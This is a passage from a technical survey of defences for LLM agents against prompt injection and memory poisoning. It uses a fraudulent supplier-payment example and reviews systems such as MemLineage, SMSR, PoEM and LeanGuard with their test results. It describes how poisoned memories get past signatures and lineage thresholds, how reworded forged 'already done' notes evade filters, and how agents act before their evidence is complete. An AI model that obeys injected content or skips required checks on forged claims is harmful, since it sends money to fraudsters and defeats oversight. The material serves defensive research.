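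For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk. It may allow a call, log it for audit, ask the user, inspect it, run it in isolation, quarantine it or block it. A high estimate can make the decision stricter, but a low one cannot authorise a call that the record does not cover. Unlike CXI, AIRGuard does not require separate authority for each field. In the accounts case, the supplier's account would presumably be the target, and the amount would be part of the expected effect.

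AIRGuard was tested on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks through reusable skills and helper files, and 50 harmless tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard cut the attack success rate from 36.3 to 5.5 percent, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 88 to 84 percent. Completion fell by more on DTAP-150, which has 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks in areas such as finance, law and coding. The table gives the DTAP-150 percentages.

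| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 6 | 94 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 1 | 90 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22 | 4 | 86 | 75 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27 | 3 | 90 | 78 |

The abstract compares AIRGuard's 76 percent for Haiku with 52 percent for ARGUS and 42 percent for MELON, two other defences. AIRGuard preserved more useful work than either, but the agent completed 94 percent with no defence. With Sonnet, AIRGuard prevented attacks in 6 percent of malicious tasks and kept the agent from completing 18 percent of harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each one does.

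Qin and colleagues also tried putting the policy in the prompt without enforcing it. With GPT-5.4-mini, this lowered the attack success rate from 22 to 17 percent, and the agent completed as many harmless tasks as before. Enforcing the policy lowered the rate to 4 percent, so most of the protection came from checking the calls. The loss of useful work also came from those checks.

On AgentTrap, 17 attacks still succeeded across the two GPT models. In 11 of them, AIRGuard failed to recognise the decisive action as dangerous. It also stopped one attack by blocking the agent from reading a list of vendors, an ordinary file for a vendor-ranking task. Some of AIRGuard's protection may therefore come from blocking harmless actions, which also makes agents fail harmless tasks.

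## Tracking where a memory came from

CXI treats a note made from an email as text that the sender can influence, even if the model has reworded it. To apply that rule when the agent later uses the note, a guard needs a record of where the note came from. Wang and colleagues list what the store should record when the agent writes a memory: the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the memory, the evidence behind it, how the agent transformed that evidence, a level of confidence and any later changes. They also want the store to separate what the agent observed from what it extracted, inferred or revised.

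Someone may alter such a record later, or it may be wrong or incomplete from the start. Cryptography deals well with alteration but does much less about errors made when the record is written.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a number computed from a text and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. If someone changes one digit of an account number in the text, the check fails. A valid signature on a memory therefore proves whose key signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

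A valid signature shows that a registered writer signed a memory and that the text has not changed since. It does not show that the memory is true or what it was derived from. Suppose the accounts agent saves a laundered record in March, a note of the supplier's account taken from an attacker's web page, and signs it with its own key, as it signs all its notes. In April a guard checks the note and correctly finds a registered writer, a valid signature and unaltered text, but the check does not reveal that the note came from the web page.

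The signature would have stopped an attacker who wrote a record directly into the database without a signing key, but in this attack the agent wrote the record.

### How MemLineage records ancestry

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that stores each memory's ancestry with it. Each entry holds the text, the writer, the time, a trust level, a list of parent entries and a weight for each parent. The writer signs all of these fields together, so an attacker who edits the trust level in the database invalidates the signature. Level 0 is for trusted material, such as the user's own requests, and level 3 is for external material, such as web pages. Level 1 is for entries that the model derived from trusted material, and level 2 is for entries that it derived from untrusted material.

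The harness also adds a hash of each signed entry to an append-only log. The log combines the hashes in a tree, so changing or removing an old entry changes the value at the top and can be detected. To delete a memory, the harness adds a marker that names the entry and gives the reason. The original line stays in the log, which still shows that the memory existed.

The parent lists form a graph. Whenever the model writes a memory, MemLineage draws an edge to it from each item that was in the context at the time. The edge's weight, between 0 and 1, estimates how much the item influenced the new memory. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set it:

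- Give every item in the context a weight of 1.
- Ask a second language model to score each item's influence.
- Measure how much attention the model paid to each item while writing, which requires access to the model's internals.

Distrust then passes along the strong edges. If *w*(*p*, *c*) is the weight of the edge from parent *p* to new entry *c*, and τ is a threshold, the rule is:

trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

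A higher number means less trust, so the entry takes the level of its least trusted strong parent. Suppose the clerk's request, at level 0, and the web page, at level 3, were both in the context when the agent wrote its note. If both edges exceed the threshold, the note gets level 3. A summary made from the note next month also gets level 3, and so does anything made from that summary, as long as every edge along the way is strong. FIDES, by contrast, keeps its labels only for a single run, according to Ouyang and Hou. After someone discovers the fraud, the same graph could help a company find every note that descends from the bad page.

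When the agent searches its memory, MemLineage checks each entry's signature and its place in the log, then puts the trust level beside the text in the prompt. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, a gate reads these labels and applies a policy on which kinds of source may supply each parameter. If the account number in a payment comes from an untrusted entry, the gate can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove the entry from the prompt and let the model try again. It can also replace the number with one from a trusted source, which for invoice 1042 would be the supplier register.

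The agent can still read the note and use it to answer a question about the supplier. Only its use in a sensitive action is restricted. The cryptography adds little delay, about 0.2 milliseconds when writing an entry and 0.08 milliseconds when checking one.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is easy to get wrong because influence can seem weaker each time the model rewrites a memory. Ouyang and Hou give an example in which the second model gives the first edge a weight of 0.9 and each later edge 0.7 times the weight of the one before.

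| Step | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.7² | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.9 × 0.7³ | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.9 × 0.7⁴ | 0.22 |

A threshold of 0.30 preserves the label for four steps, though only just at the fourth. At the fifth, the weight is 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the edge no longer counts and the memory loses its link to the web page. Raising the threshold makes this worse, since fewer edges then pass on distrust. A developer who tests only a single step may miss the problem, because the weight there is 0.9, well above the threshold.

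For chains of five steps, Ouyang and Hou advise a threshold of 0.10 or less, although by the arithmetic any value below 0.216 would preserve the label. Of the seven thresholds they tested, 0.10 was the highest that worked at five steps, and the next one up was 0.30. The extra margin still seems wise, because the starting weight and the rate of decline were assumptions, and a real scoring model might be less regular.

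Losing the label is serious because MemLineage treats an entry with no strong parent as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this conservative because the system doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor, but it is the most permissive choice for the gate. An attacker only has to make the note's connection to the web page look weak for the note to be treated as trusted.

They tried three ways of doing this, and all of them got past the default settings:

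- The agent saved a memory without recording the untrusted parent at all.
- The untrusted parent had a weight of 0.20, below a threshold of 0.3, while trusted parents had high weights.
- A chain of five rewrites reduced the last weight to 0.22.

Stricter settings stopped each one. They block sensitive actions that rest on a memory with no recorded parent, count any recorded untrusted parent however small its weight, and lower the threshold for long chains. The rule about missing parents would also wrongly block an email that the user had asked for in a directly saved reminder, since such a reminder has no parent.

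Giving every item a weight of 1 prevents fading for any threshold below 1. But then everything the agent writes while a supplier's email is open counts as derived from that email, including a note about the clerk's holiday dates.

### What the MemLineage tests covered

The main test used a script in place of a live model, with fixed attacks, so every attack either always succeeded or always failed.

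| Defence | Record from an unregistered writer | Poisoned experience signed by the agent | Untrusted text turned into the agent's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The middle row is good evidence for the limits of signatures. The bottom row is weaker evidence for MemLineage than it looks, because every parent in this test had a weight of 1. The result shows that the rule and the gate work when the graph is complete, but not that a language model can estimate influence well. Ouyang and Hou also used scripted scores when they tested estimation by a language model, and they left the attention method for later work.

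MemLineage was also tested on live models in a small experiment. In one session the agent summarised a vendor's document, and in the next it saw only the summary. With no defence, GPT-5.3-codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials (25 percent) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20 percent). With MemLineage neither model sent it, though with so few trials the true rate for GPT-5.3-codex could still be as high as 16 percent. GPT-5.2 never sent the email even without a defence, so its results can't show whether MemLineage works.

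Another test used six banking cases from AgentDojo, each pairing a user's task with an attack. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in one of the six. Ouyang and Hou then instructed the agent to trust workflow records in tool outputs, and wrote the injected text to look like such a record. Without a defence, the attack then succeeded in all six cases. MemLineage stopped every attack under both conditions, so it prevented one successful attack under the first and six under the second.

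AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so these runs tested the gate but not the tracking of ancestry. Refusing the bad call let the credulous agent complete two of the six user tasks, no more than with no defence, while replacing the attacker's values with trusted ones let it complete four. The trusted values came from the benchmark's record of the correct bill. A company would need its own labelled source, such as an authenticated connection to the bank or the register.

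### What a filter cannot guarantee

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) presents a theorem against relying on a filter that checks memories for suspicious content at retrieval, instead of tracking where they came from. The theorem covers filters that use a fixed rule to decide whether a memory may enter the context, and that see only the memory's text and the query. It assumes that for any query, some fluent text is close enough in meaning for the search to return it. Under that assumption, an attacker who can adapt without limit can always find a harmful record that the filter admits, so no such filter can certify a worst-case attack success rate below 100 percent.

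For example, a useful filter for the accounts agent has to admit a note about a genuine change of bank, but a fraudster can write the same note with a different account number. Sharma's proof constructs this kind of record by adding a false claim in ordinary language to fluent text on the right topic.

As worded, the theorem is broader than its proof supports. A filter that rejected every record would admit no harmful ones, although it would be useless. A filter with the supplier's correct account number built in would reject the fraudster's. The proof holds for a filter that must admit new facts without any way to check them, as memory filters usually must. It doesn't apply to a defence such as MemShield, which checks who wrote the records and when.

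The theorem concerns the worst case, so a filter could still catch many attacks in practice. But Sharma tested a filter that looked for listed keywords, unusual wording and unusual meaning, and on all 15 test questions it let through attacks written as ordinary company policy.

### Voting over random samples

Sharma's own system, SMSR, first tags each memory, using a secret key on a server to compute the tag from the text, the session and the time. The search ignores any record without a valid tag. As expected, this reduced the success rate of attacks that wrote directly to the store from between 93 and 100 percent to zero. It did not stop a legitimate user from getting the agent to save a false policy, because the server tagged that record like any other.

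For this attacker, SMSR limits how often the false record reaches the model. The search returns 20 records. SMSR picks five at random and has the model answer from those alone. It does this five times, with a new sample each time. A second language model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and SMSR returns an answer with the most common label.

Suppose two of the 20 records are poisoned. There are 15,504 ways to choose five records from 20, and 8,568 ways to choose five from the 18 honest ones. A sample is therefore clean with probability 8,568 / 15,504, or about 0.553, and contains at least one poisoned record with probability 0.447. Sharma assumes the worst, that every poisoned sample produces the malicious answer. The attacker then gets a majority when at least three of the five samples are poisoned:

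10 × 0.447³ × 0.553² + 5 × 0.447⁴ × 0.553 + 0.447⁵ ≈ 0.40

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five samples are poisoned. The certificate limits the attack's success rate to at most 40 percent, which is weak protection when the action is a payment. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens.

| Poisoned records among 20 | Chance that a sample is clean | Highest certified attack success | Records the search must return to bring this to 10% or less |
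|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 68.4% | 57 |

At this size, Sharma tested only attacks with one poisoned record, which succeeded in 8.0 percent of 450 trials. With only ten honest records in the store, attacks succeeded 37.8 percent of the time with one poisoned record and 92.7 percent with three, both close to their certified limits. In another test, the attacker planted the record through ordinary questions, so the agent wrote it and the server tagged it. SMSR cut the success rate of this attack from 65.3 to 5.3 percent.

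The vote has to count labels, not exact wording. If two samples give the same false spending limit and three are differently worded versions of "I don't know", counting identical answers picks the false limit. In a single run over 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3 percent of the time when the vote counted exact wording and 13.3 percent when it counted labels on the same answers.

### What the certificate assumes

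The guarantee holds only if the search returns a limited number of poisoned records. Sharma suggests setting write quotas for each user and removing near-duplicates. These would help against a careless attacker, but a fraudster who can send one email to the accounts agent can usually send two, and a second poisoned record raises the certified limit from 10 to 40 percent. The guarantee also depends on the tag controlling every write. Anyone who steals the key or finds a write path that avoids the server can add as many records as they like.

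The second language model must also label the answers correctly. Sharma's tests specified the right answer and the malicious one for each question in advance, but an accounts department using the vote would not already know which account number was malicious. Two Claude models agreed on 97.6 percent of 84 answers, so their labels were consistent in this test, but answers written to fool the labelling model could still mislead it.

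The proof also doesn't quite match the algorithm, because it assumes that the attacker needs a majority, while the algorithm returns the most common of three labels. With five samples, two malicious answers can tie with two of another label. With seven, which Sharma suggests to tighten the limit, three malicious answers win if the other four split evenly between the correct label and the third one. The stated limit for seven samples is therefore safe only if the rule requires a true majority.

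SMSR also makes ten model calls for each question and reduces correct answers to ordinary questions from 90 to 85 percent. Sharma's version of A-MemGuard, which compares an answer based on memory with one given without it, allowed 3.8 percent of attacks on the same store of 20 honest records. SMSR allowed 8.0 percent but, unlike A-MemGuard, comes with a certificate. SMSR also samples honest and false records alike, which is a drawback for payments. If only one honest note contains the supplier's account, three samples in four will lack it.

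### Changing a stored score

Many memory systems keep a score for each record and adjust it with experience, as MAPLE-Guard does after each task. If the score is an ordinary database field, someone with access to the database could raise a forged note's score. The signature on the note's text would still be valid, and the new score would look like any other.

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a way to tell authorised changes to memories from unauthorised ones. Each memory has a retrieval weight between 0.1 and 3.0 that affects how readily the search returns it. Good outcomes raise the weight and bad ones lower it. At the default setting, a first good outcome multiplies it by about 1.16 and a first bad one by about 0.86. Because the weight cannot fall below 0.1, a run of bad outcomes cannot delete a memory.

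One system identity, the housekeeper, signs every change to a memory's weight. Its signature covers the company, the memory, the old and new weights, and a link to the memory's signed history. Nobody can reuse the signature for another memory, and the database rejects a change whose old weight doesn't match the current one. An auditor can replay the whole sequence and compare the result with the live value. In Saidi's tests, the system detected or rejected every unauthorised change, and an authorised one took about 5 milliseconds. An administrator with full control of the database could still write a false weight, but the audit would expose it.

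MutMem also stores signed labels on suspicious memories, such as "poison likely", and keeps the earlier labels when a new one replaces them. Saidi tested these labels with 100 questions and five false passages for each. All 500 passages had valid signatures and stayed in the store, consistent with Saidi's warning that a memory can be intact and still be false. Without the labels, the search returned at least one false passage in the top five results for 94 questions. Using the labels kept false passages out of the top five for every question and raised the number of correct answers under attack from 40 to 65.

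However, Saidi had calibrated the detector on the same 100 questions. It looks for several passages from one session that begin with the same unusual, question-like wording. The experiment shows that correct labels help a great deal, but it doesn't show that the detector would correctly label a different attack.

A signed change can also be wrong. Suppose the accounts agent pays a fraudster's account and the bank accepts the transfer. If the system counts the accepted transfer as a good outcome, the housekeeper will sign a higher weight for the false note, and the audit will find nothing wrong.

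### Valid memories with incomplete sources

A guard that requires complete sources can also discard sound memories. For example, a note about the supplier's new bank may cite only an email, even though a clerk confirmed the change in an earlier session. If the guard checks only the email, it may reject the note.

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) compared 400 memories that models had written from long conversations with the passages each memory cited. They then added up to 12 passages found by searching the earlier history. The cited passages gave too little support for 187 memories, but the added passages provided enough for 112 of those, or about 60 percent. Around a fifth of all the memories remained unsupported, although the search may have missed some evidence. Two language models assigned the labels, with a further review where they disagreed, and human reviewers agreed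 with 96 percent of a sample.

Three other models then decided which memories to keep. The table gives the percentages for the 112 valid memories with incomplete citations and the 78 memories that the history did not support.

| Model | Valid ones kept, citations only | Valid ones kept, with earlier history | Unsupported ones kept, citations only | Unsupported ones kept, with earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
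| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 82.1 | 93.8 | 84.6 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.0 | 95.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 83.3 | 89.7 |

Searching the earlier history clearly helps keep valid memories, but it does little to keep out unsupported ones, and with two of the three models it let more of them in. One reason is that a false memory can combine true facts. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The false memory was that she was building the academy with their support. Each part has some basis in the history, so a checker that finds those parts may accept the whole memory. When Liu and Zhao spread the plausible facts over several passages, Qwen caught only 8.6 to 11.4 percent of the false combinations, depending on the checking method.

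Checking each part of a memory separately can make a model reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao took valid memories and asked the models to verify four extra details as well, all of them true. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent and Llama's from 97.4 to 35.5 percent, while Qwen's barely changed. Depending on the model it used, a company that made its memory checks more thorough could therefore reject most of its valid memories without noticing.

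In a further test, losing a valid memory did as much damage as distorting it. On questions that needed the memory, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, and distorting it raised the rate by 84 to 93 points. However, the model only had to answer questions, and it had no other source of information. An accounts agent that has lost the supplier's account number can query the register or ask the clerk, but if it has a false number, it may send the money to a fraudster. Strict checks therefore make more sense for a note that could affect where a payment goes than for one about the supplier's delivery days.

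## Checking that evidence is true, current and sufficient

A guard can trace the supplier's account number to its exact source and still approve a bad payment, so it also has to check that the evidence is true, current and sufficient to justify the payment. Someone may have mistyped the number in the supplier register. The number may have been right on Monday, when the agent read it, and wrong by Friday, when the money goes out. Or the number may be correct, but nobody has checked whether the company already paid invoice 1042 last week.

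### Claims about the agent's own past

Claims about what the agent has already done are among the easiest to check. Suppose the accounts agent must phone the supplier to confirm new bank details before using them. If its memory contains a note that it has already called, it may skip the call. The FARMA attack plants false notes of this kind, which contain no instructions and read like ordinary entries in the agent's record of its own reasoning.

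In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested SENTINEL, the defence published with FARMA, which drops notes containing suspicious phrases, figures or openings. SENTINEL stopped all the original forgeries. Rahman and Kim then gave a language model the list of suspicious signals and asked it to write notes without them. On each of three models, the first batch of eight notes included at least one that got past the filter and fooled the agent.

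Their own defence, PoEM, ignores the note's wording and consults a log of the safety steps that have actually run. Only the code that carries out the agent's actions can write to this log. Whenever a safety step runs, the code records an event with a check value *m*:

*m*ᵢ = HMAC(*k*; *a*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *a* is the safety step, *x* is what the step concerned (such as a particular supplier) and *s* is its position in the sequence. HMAC is a function that nobody can compute without the secret key *k*. Each value is computed partly from the previous one, so altering an old event without the key breaks the chain.

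When the agent proposes to skip a step, PoEM verifies the chain and looks for an event with the same step and subject. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step; otherwise, the harness runs it. An attacker can word the claim "I phoned the supplier" in any way, but the event exists only if the call took place.

The table compares PoEM with other defences, as percentages.

| Defence | Reworded forgeries that succeeded, GPT-4o | Reworded forgeries that succeeded, Llama 3.1 8B | Justified skips allowed, GPT-4o |
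|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 44 | 100 |
| SENTINEL | 99 | 43 | 67 |
| Filter for unusual notes | 85 | 43 | 100 |
| Signatures | 99 | 44 | 100 |
| Always run the step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoEM | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Signatures failed because the attacker wrote through a plugin that was allowed to sign. PoEM's result was zero because its rule overrides every skip that no event supports, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed.

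Rahman and Kim describe running the step every time as "entirely useless", which seems too harsh. The agent still finishes its task, but repeats a check it could have skipped. Repeating a register query may be simpler than maintaining a log, though the log is probably worth having if the check is a phone call to the supplier. They also conclude that the threat grows as models improve, because the forgeries fooled GPT-4o more often than Llama. They tested only three models, none newer than 2024, which is too few to establish that.

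PoEM protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to it. Its events have no field for the outcome of a step so, as described, a phone call in which the supplier denied changing banks would justify skipping a step later as well as one in which the supplier confirmed the change. Events also never expire, so a call made in January would still count after the account changed in March. Rahman and Kim acknowledge this last problem and recommend an expiry date or a repeated check.

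### Separate verifiers for each fact

Most facts behind a payment concern the outside world, so the agent's own log cannot settle them. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, study agents that read screenshots, web pages and documents. If such an agent misreads the account number on a scanned invoice, it can pay the wrong account without any attack. Their design, evidence-carrying agents (ECA), lets the model propose a tool call but accepts nothing the model writes as evidence for it. A call goes through four steps:

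1. A schema for the tool lists the facts that the call depends on. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the content must reflect what the user wanted, and the policy must permit the attachment.
2. Separate verifiers examine the original material. One reads the web page's code, another recognises text in the image, and a third reads the description that the page provides for screen readers.
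3. Each verifier issues certificates for what it finds. A certificate gives the type of fact, its value, where and when the verifier found it, a level of confidence, and whether the source is trusted.
4. A gate with fixed rules checks that the certificates cover every fact on the list. It can allow the call, ask the user or block the call.

The design makes the remaining risk easier to measure. The probability that an unsupported claim gets a call allowed is at most

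δ(schema) + δ(software) + Σ ε(*p*)

The first term is the chance that the schema omits an essential fact, and the second is the chance that a software fault bypasses the gate. Each ε(*p*) is the chance that a verifier wrongly certifies the unsupported fact *p*. If there were one unsupported fact and these chances were 0.5, 0.1 and 1 percent, respectively, the bound would be 1.6 percent.

If two verifiers are each wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, requiring them to agree lowers the risk of error to 0.25 percent. But whoever writes a web page controls both its code and its appearance, and could fool both verifiers at once. ECA therefore relies on sources outside the page: the user's instruction, the browser's or operating system's record of where content came from, and lists of approved sites and recipients.

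In tests, 40 percent of attacks based on false beliefs got past the gate when ECA did not compare verifiers. The full system carried out no unsafe actions in 200 end-to-end tasks or 120 browser tasks, although the true rates could be as high as 2.7 and 4.3 percent, respectively. Direct attacks on the verifiers initially bypassed the gate 15 percent of the time, but after four fixes none of 1,700 attempts succeeded. A larger test on 7,488 tasks used certificates that were assumed to be correct, so it shows only that the gate applies its rules properly.

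For invoice 1042, a verifier could certify that the total field contains 48,200 euros. This check would catch a misreading, but a fraudulent invoice would also pass it. To check whether the company owes the money, the guard needs a source that the sender cannot write to, such as the purchase order.

### Why copies count once

Consulting more sources helps only if they are independent. If three sources each have a 10 percent chance of giving the wrong account number, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 percent. If two of them copied the number from the third, that chance is still 10 percent. The planted records in the MemMorph experiments, for example, all had the same author. Sources can also share an origin when everyone in the company is honest. If a colleague updated the supplier register from a fraudster's email, the register, the email and the agent's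 note count as one source.

Copies of a false page can also push the official record out of the search results. If a search returns only the top three pages, a general query about a supplier's bank account might return three copies of the false page, so the model never sees the record. If the query names the record's reference number, the search could rank the record first and would then return it however many copies ranked below it.

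*Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) tested whether a model could find such queries by itself, using 48 fictional cases about archives and storage vaults. Each case began with a provisional notice and several coordinated pages that gave the same false answer, while the true record was elsewhere in the document store. One version of the system wrote ordinary search queries, while the other, Socrates-RAG, first identified an unsettled fact that would decide between the competing answers and then searched for it. Both versions used the same model, could make two searches, and had to abstain unless they could cite a controlling official record.

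Socrates-RAG answered 45 of 48 cases correctly, compared with 38 for ordinary queries. The whole difference came from the 24 cases in which one record led to another, where it gave 21 correct answers, compared with 14 for ordinary queries. Socrates-RAG also produced nearly twice as much text. Two existing defences that only filtered or combined the initial pages got no cases right, as expected, since none of those pages contained the truth. One of these defences, RobustRAG, gave a false answer in every case.

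Socrates-RAG does not detect which pages share an origin. Zhao and colleagues recorded that information for scoring but hid it from the system, which relied on finding the official record. The system identified that record by its text, so an attacker might be able to forge a page that passed as official. The tests did not include attacks designed against the system. The check is easier for a company's guard, because it can query the supplier register directly instead of identifying an official record by its wording.

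### When the facts change after the check

Information that was true when a guard checked it can be false by the time a payment is made. In computer security, this is called a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. For example, suppose a guard checks a supplier's account against the register on Monday and the second approver signs on Thursday. If the supplier's account changes in between, the account the guard checked is no longer the right one.

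*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a claim at $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the payment now needs a senior reviewer.

Their controller ties each permission to the facts behind it:

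1. When it permits an action, it saves every input to the decision with its value and version. For the claim, these include the amount, the $5,000 limit and the policy in force.
2. It adds new events to an ordered log. If one changes a saved input, the controller marks the permission as stale and decides again. The old permission stays stale even if the value later changes back.
3. Just before the software calls the payment service, it asks whether the permission is still current. No new event may enter the log between this check and the call.

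A simpler guard could compare the amount with the limit just before paying, and would also catch the $7,200. The saved inputs matter when the new value is also within the limit. If the estimate rises to $4,900, the simpler guard would allow the payment even though the approver never saw that figure.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the controller on 42 cases they had written themselves. It identified all 15 approvals that later became invalid, holding 14 of the actions and arranging compensation for one that had already gone through. The comparison system found none, but they had built it never to recheck approvals, so almost any recheck would have beaten it. The controller's drawbacks are more useful to know. The share of proposed actions sent to a person rose from 12 to 33 percent, and the controller unnecessarily held one of 15 harmless cases because an amount had changed, even though it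 stayed within the same limit.

The controller also needs a list of relevant facts. When it treated every change in a case as relevant, it made 74 repeat decisions across five cases that each had 10 to 20 unrelated events. With the list, it made none. But if the list leaves out a relevant fact, the controller will miss changes to it.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) binds the user's confirmation in a similar way and, like Agenra, runs its rules in Lean. Before deciding on a call, it takes a snapshot of the relevant records and computes a digest, a short code that changes if the records do. The user's confirmation covers the exact call, the details shown on the screen and this digest. If the supplier's account changes afterwards, the confirmation no longer matches and the user has to confirm again.

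LeanGuard also records a call as under way before running it. If the connection to the bank fails and nobody knows whether the money was sent, the record stays and blocks a second attempt.

Five Qwen models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters ran customer-service tasks from τ²-bench with and without the guard. Without it, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With it, they carried out none. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when the guard simply refused, and to 70.9 percent when it also explained which rule the call had broken. The drop to 70.9 percent could be due to chance. The tests show that the guard enforces its rules with a modest loss of task success, but not how much the digest contributes, because they did not measure stale facts separately.

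Both designs depend on the change reaching the company's systems. If the supplier moved banks yesterday and nobody has updated the register, the register's digest stays the same and the old account passes the check.

### A stale record can look valid

A better model cannot always make up for a missing update. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, prove this for cases in which the request and the stored record look exactly the same whether the record is valid or stale. A system that sees only these two things has no basis for treating the cases differently, so it will be wrong in some of them. Its average loss per decision is at least

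*p* × *q* × Δ

When the text doesn't show which of two states holds, an agent's average loss is at least *p* × *q* × Δ. Here *p* is the share of decisions with this ambiguity, *q* is the share of those in which the rarer state holds, and Δ is the minimum combined loss from taking the same action in both states. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments from notes that all look equally good, but 20 are stale. If using a stale note or ignoring a valid one each causes a loss of one unit, the average loss is at least 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Using every note causes 20 bad payments, while ignoring every note discards 80 valid ones. The bound does not depend on the model's size, because the missing information isn't in the text.

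Kang and colleagues removed dates from their test material to create this situation. A real note may have a date, which helps somewhat, but an account number can still be valid after five years or be stale within a week.

After each task, one system learns whether using a memory helped or hurt compared with answering without it, and uses this to decide whether to trust that memory, or the whole store, next time. It beat the better of two fixed policies in all 30 main test settings, but did worse when results came late. In a store of 16 facts, the basic version was 5.8 points ahead of the better fixed policy when results came after one task, but 24.4 points behind when they came after 96 tasks. A variant that relied more on evidence from other facts stayed ahead.

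Learning from results is suitable when an apology is enough, as when an assistant uses an old address. Like MAPLE-Guard, though, it comes too late to prevent a wrong payment. The proof does not rule out other sources of information, and the obvious one for a payment is a fresh observation, obtained by asking the register, the bank or the supplier before paying.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

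Agents often act without making the lookups available to them. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must refund a duplicate charge. The agent may refund the right charge for the right amount without checking that the charge was a duplicate, or after checking a different charge of the same amount. An evaluation based only on the result would count either refund as correct.

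Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Each case lists the facts that the agent must establish before each action, and the agent does not see the list. After the run, ordinary code checks the record and counts an action as supported only if the agent had established every listed fact, about the right person or object, before acting. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses.

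The models were right in 78 to 98 percent of cases when they only had to judge a proposed action, but they succeeded in 31 to 61 percent when they had to investigate and then carry out one action. The main problem was that agents acted before the evidence was complete, which happened in 37.0 to 66.9 percent of the runs where they attempted the action. When they waited for the evidence, they acted correctly at least 93 percent of the time in nine of the ten combinations. When the right outcome was to do nothing, agents stopped investigating too early 22 to 63 percent of the time.

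Some of these failures may reflect how strictly the researchers defined the required evidence more than errors by the agent. Lin and colleagues' next experiment is harder to explain that way. They made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases, and three combinations of model and harness still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 percent of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record.

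A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. Oddly, agents became more cautious when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record. The number of runs in which the agent acted fell from 23 to 6 out of 43 for two combinations, and from 20 to 10 for the third. The claim may have drawn attention to the gap, but the experiment doesn't show why it had this effect.

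These results suggest that a guard should keep its own list of required facts for each consequential action and block the call until the agent or the guard has looked them up. Forcing the lookup could fix much of the problem, because the agent performs well once the evidence is complete.

### Advice and enforcement

A lookup can fail without any sign. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a normal-looking answer to at least one such request. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large.

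The guard SilentGuard checks a count by running two more queries. One reverses the last condition of the original query, and the other drops that condition. The original count plus the count from the reversed query must equal the count from the query without the condition. For example, suppose a company has 120 invoices from this year, of which 30 are unpaid. The query for this year's unpaid invoices should return 30, the query for paid ones 90, and the query without the payment condition 120. If the database fails to apply the payment condition, all three queries return 120. Because 120 + 120 does not equal 120, the guard can detect the fault without having the correct count.

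Dip and colleagues then tested what agents do with this information by having seven open-weight models count records in a catalogue whose software had silent faults. In some conditions, another language model judged the result, with or without seeing the answers to the extra queries. Depending on the condition, this judge could advise the agent or block the count.

| Condition | Wrong counts in faulted runs |
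|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% |
| Judge without the check results, advice only | 71.7% |
| Judge without the check results, able to block | 70.8% |
| Judge with the check results, advice only | 71.2% |
| Judge with the check results, able to block | 6.1% |
| Warning from the check | 70.1% |
| Warning, and a prompt allowing "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| SilentGuard, which withholds the count | 1.7% |

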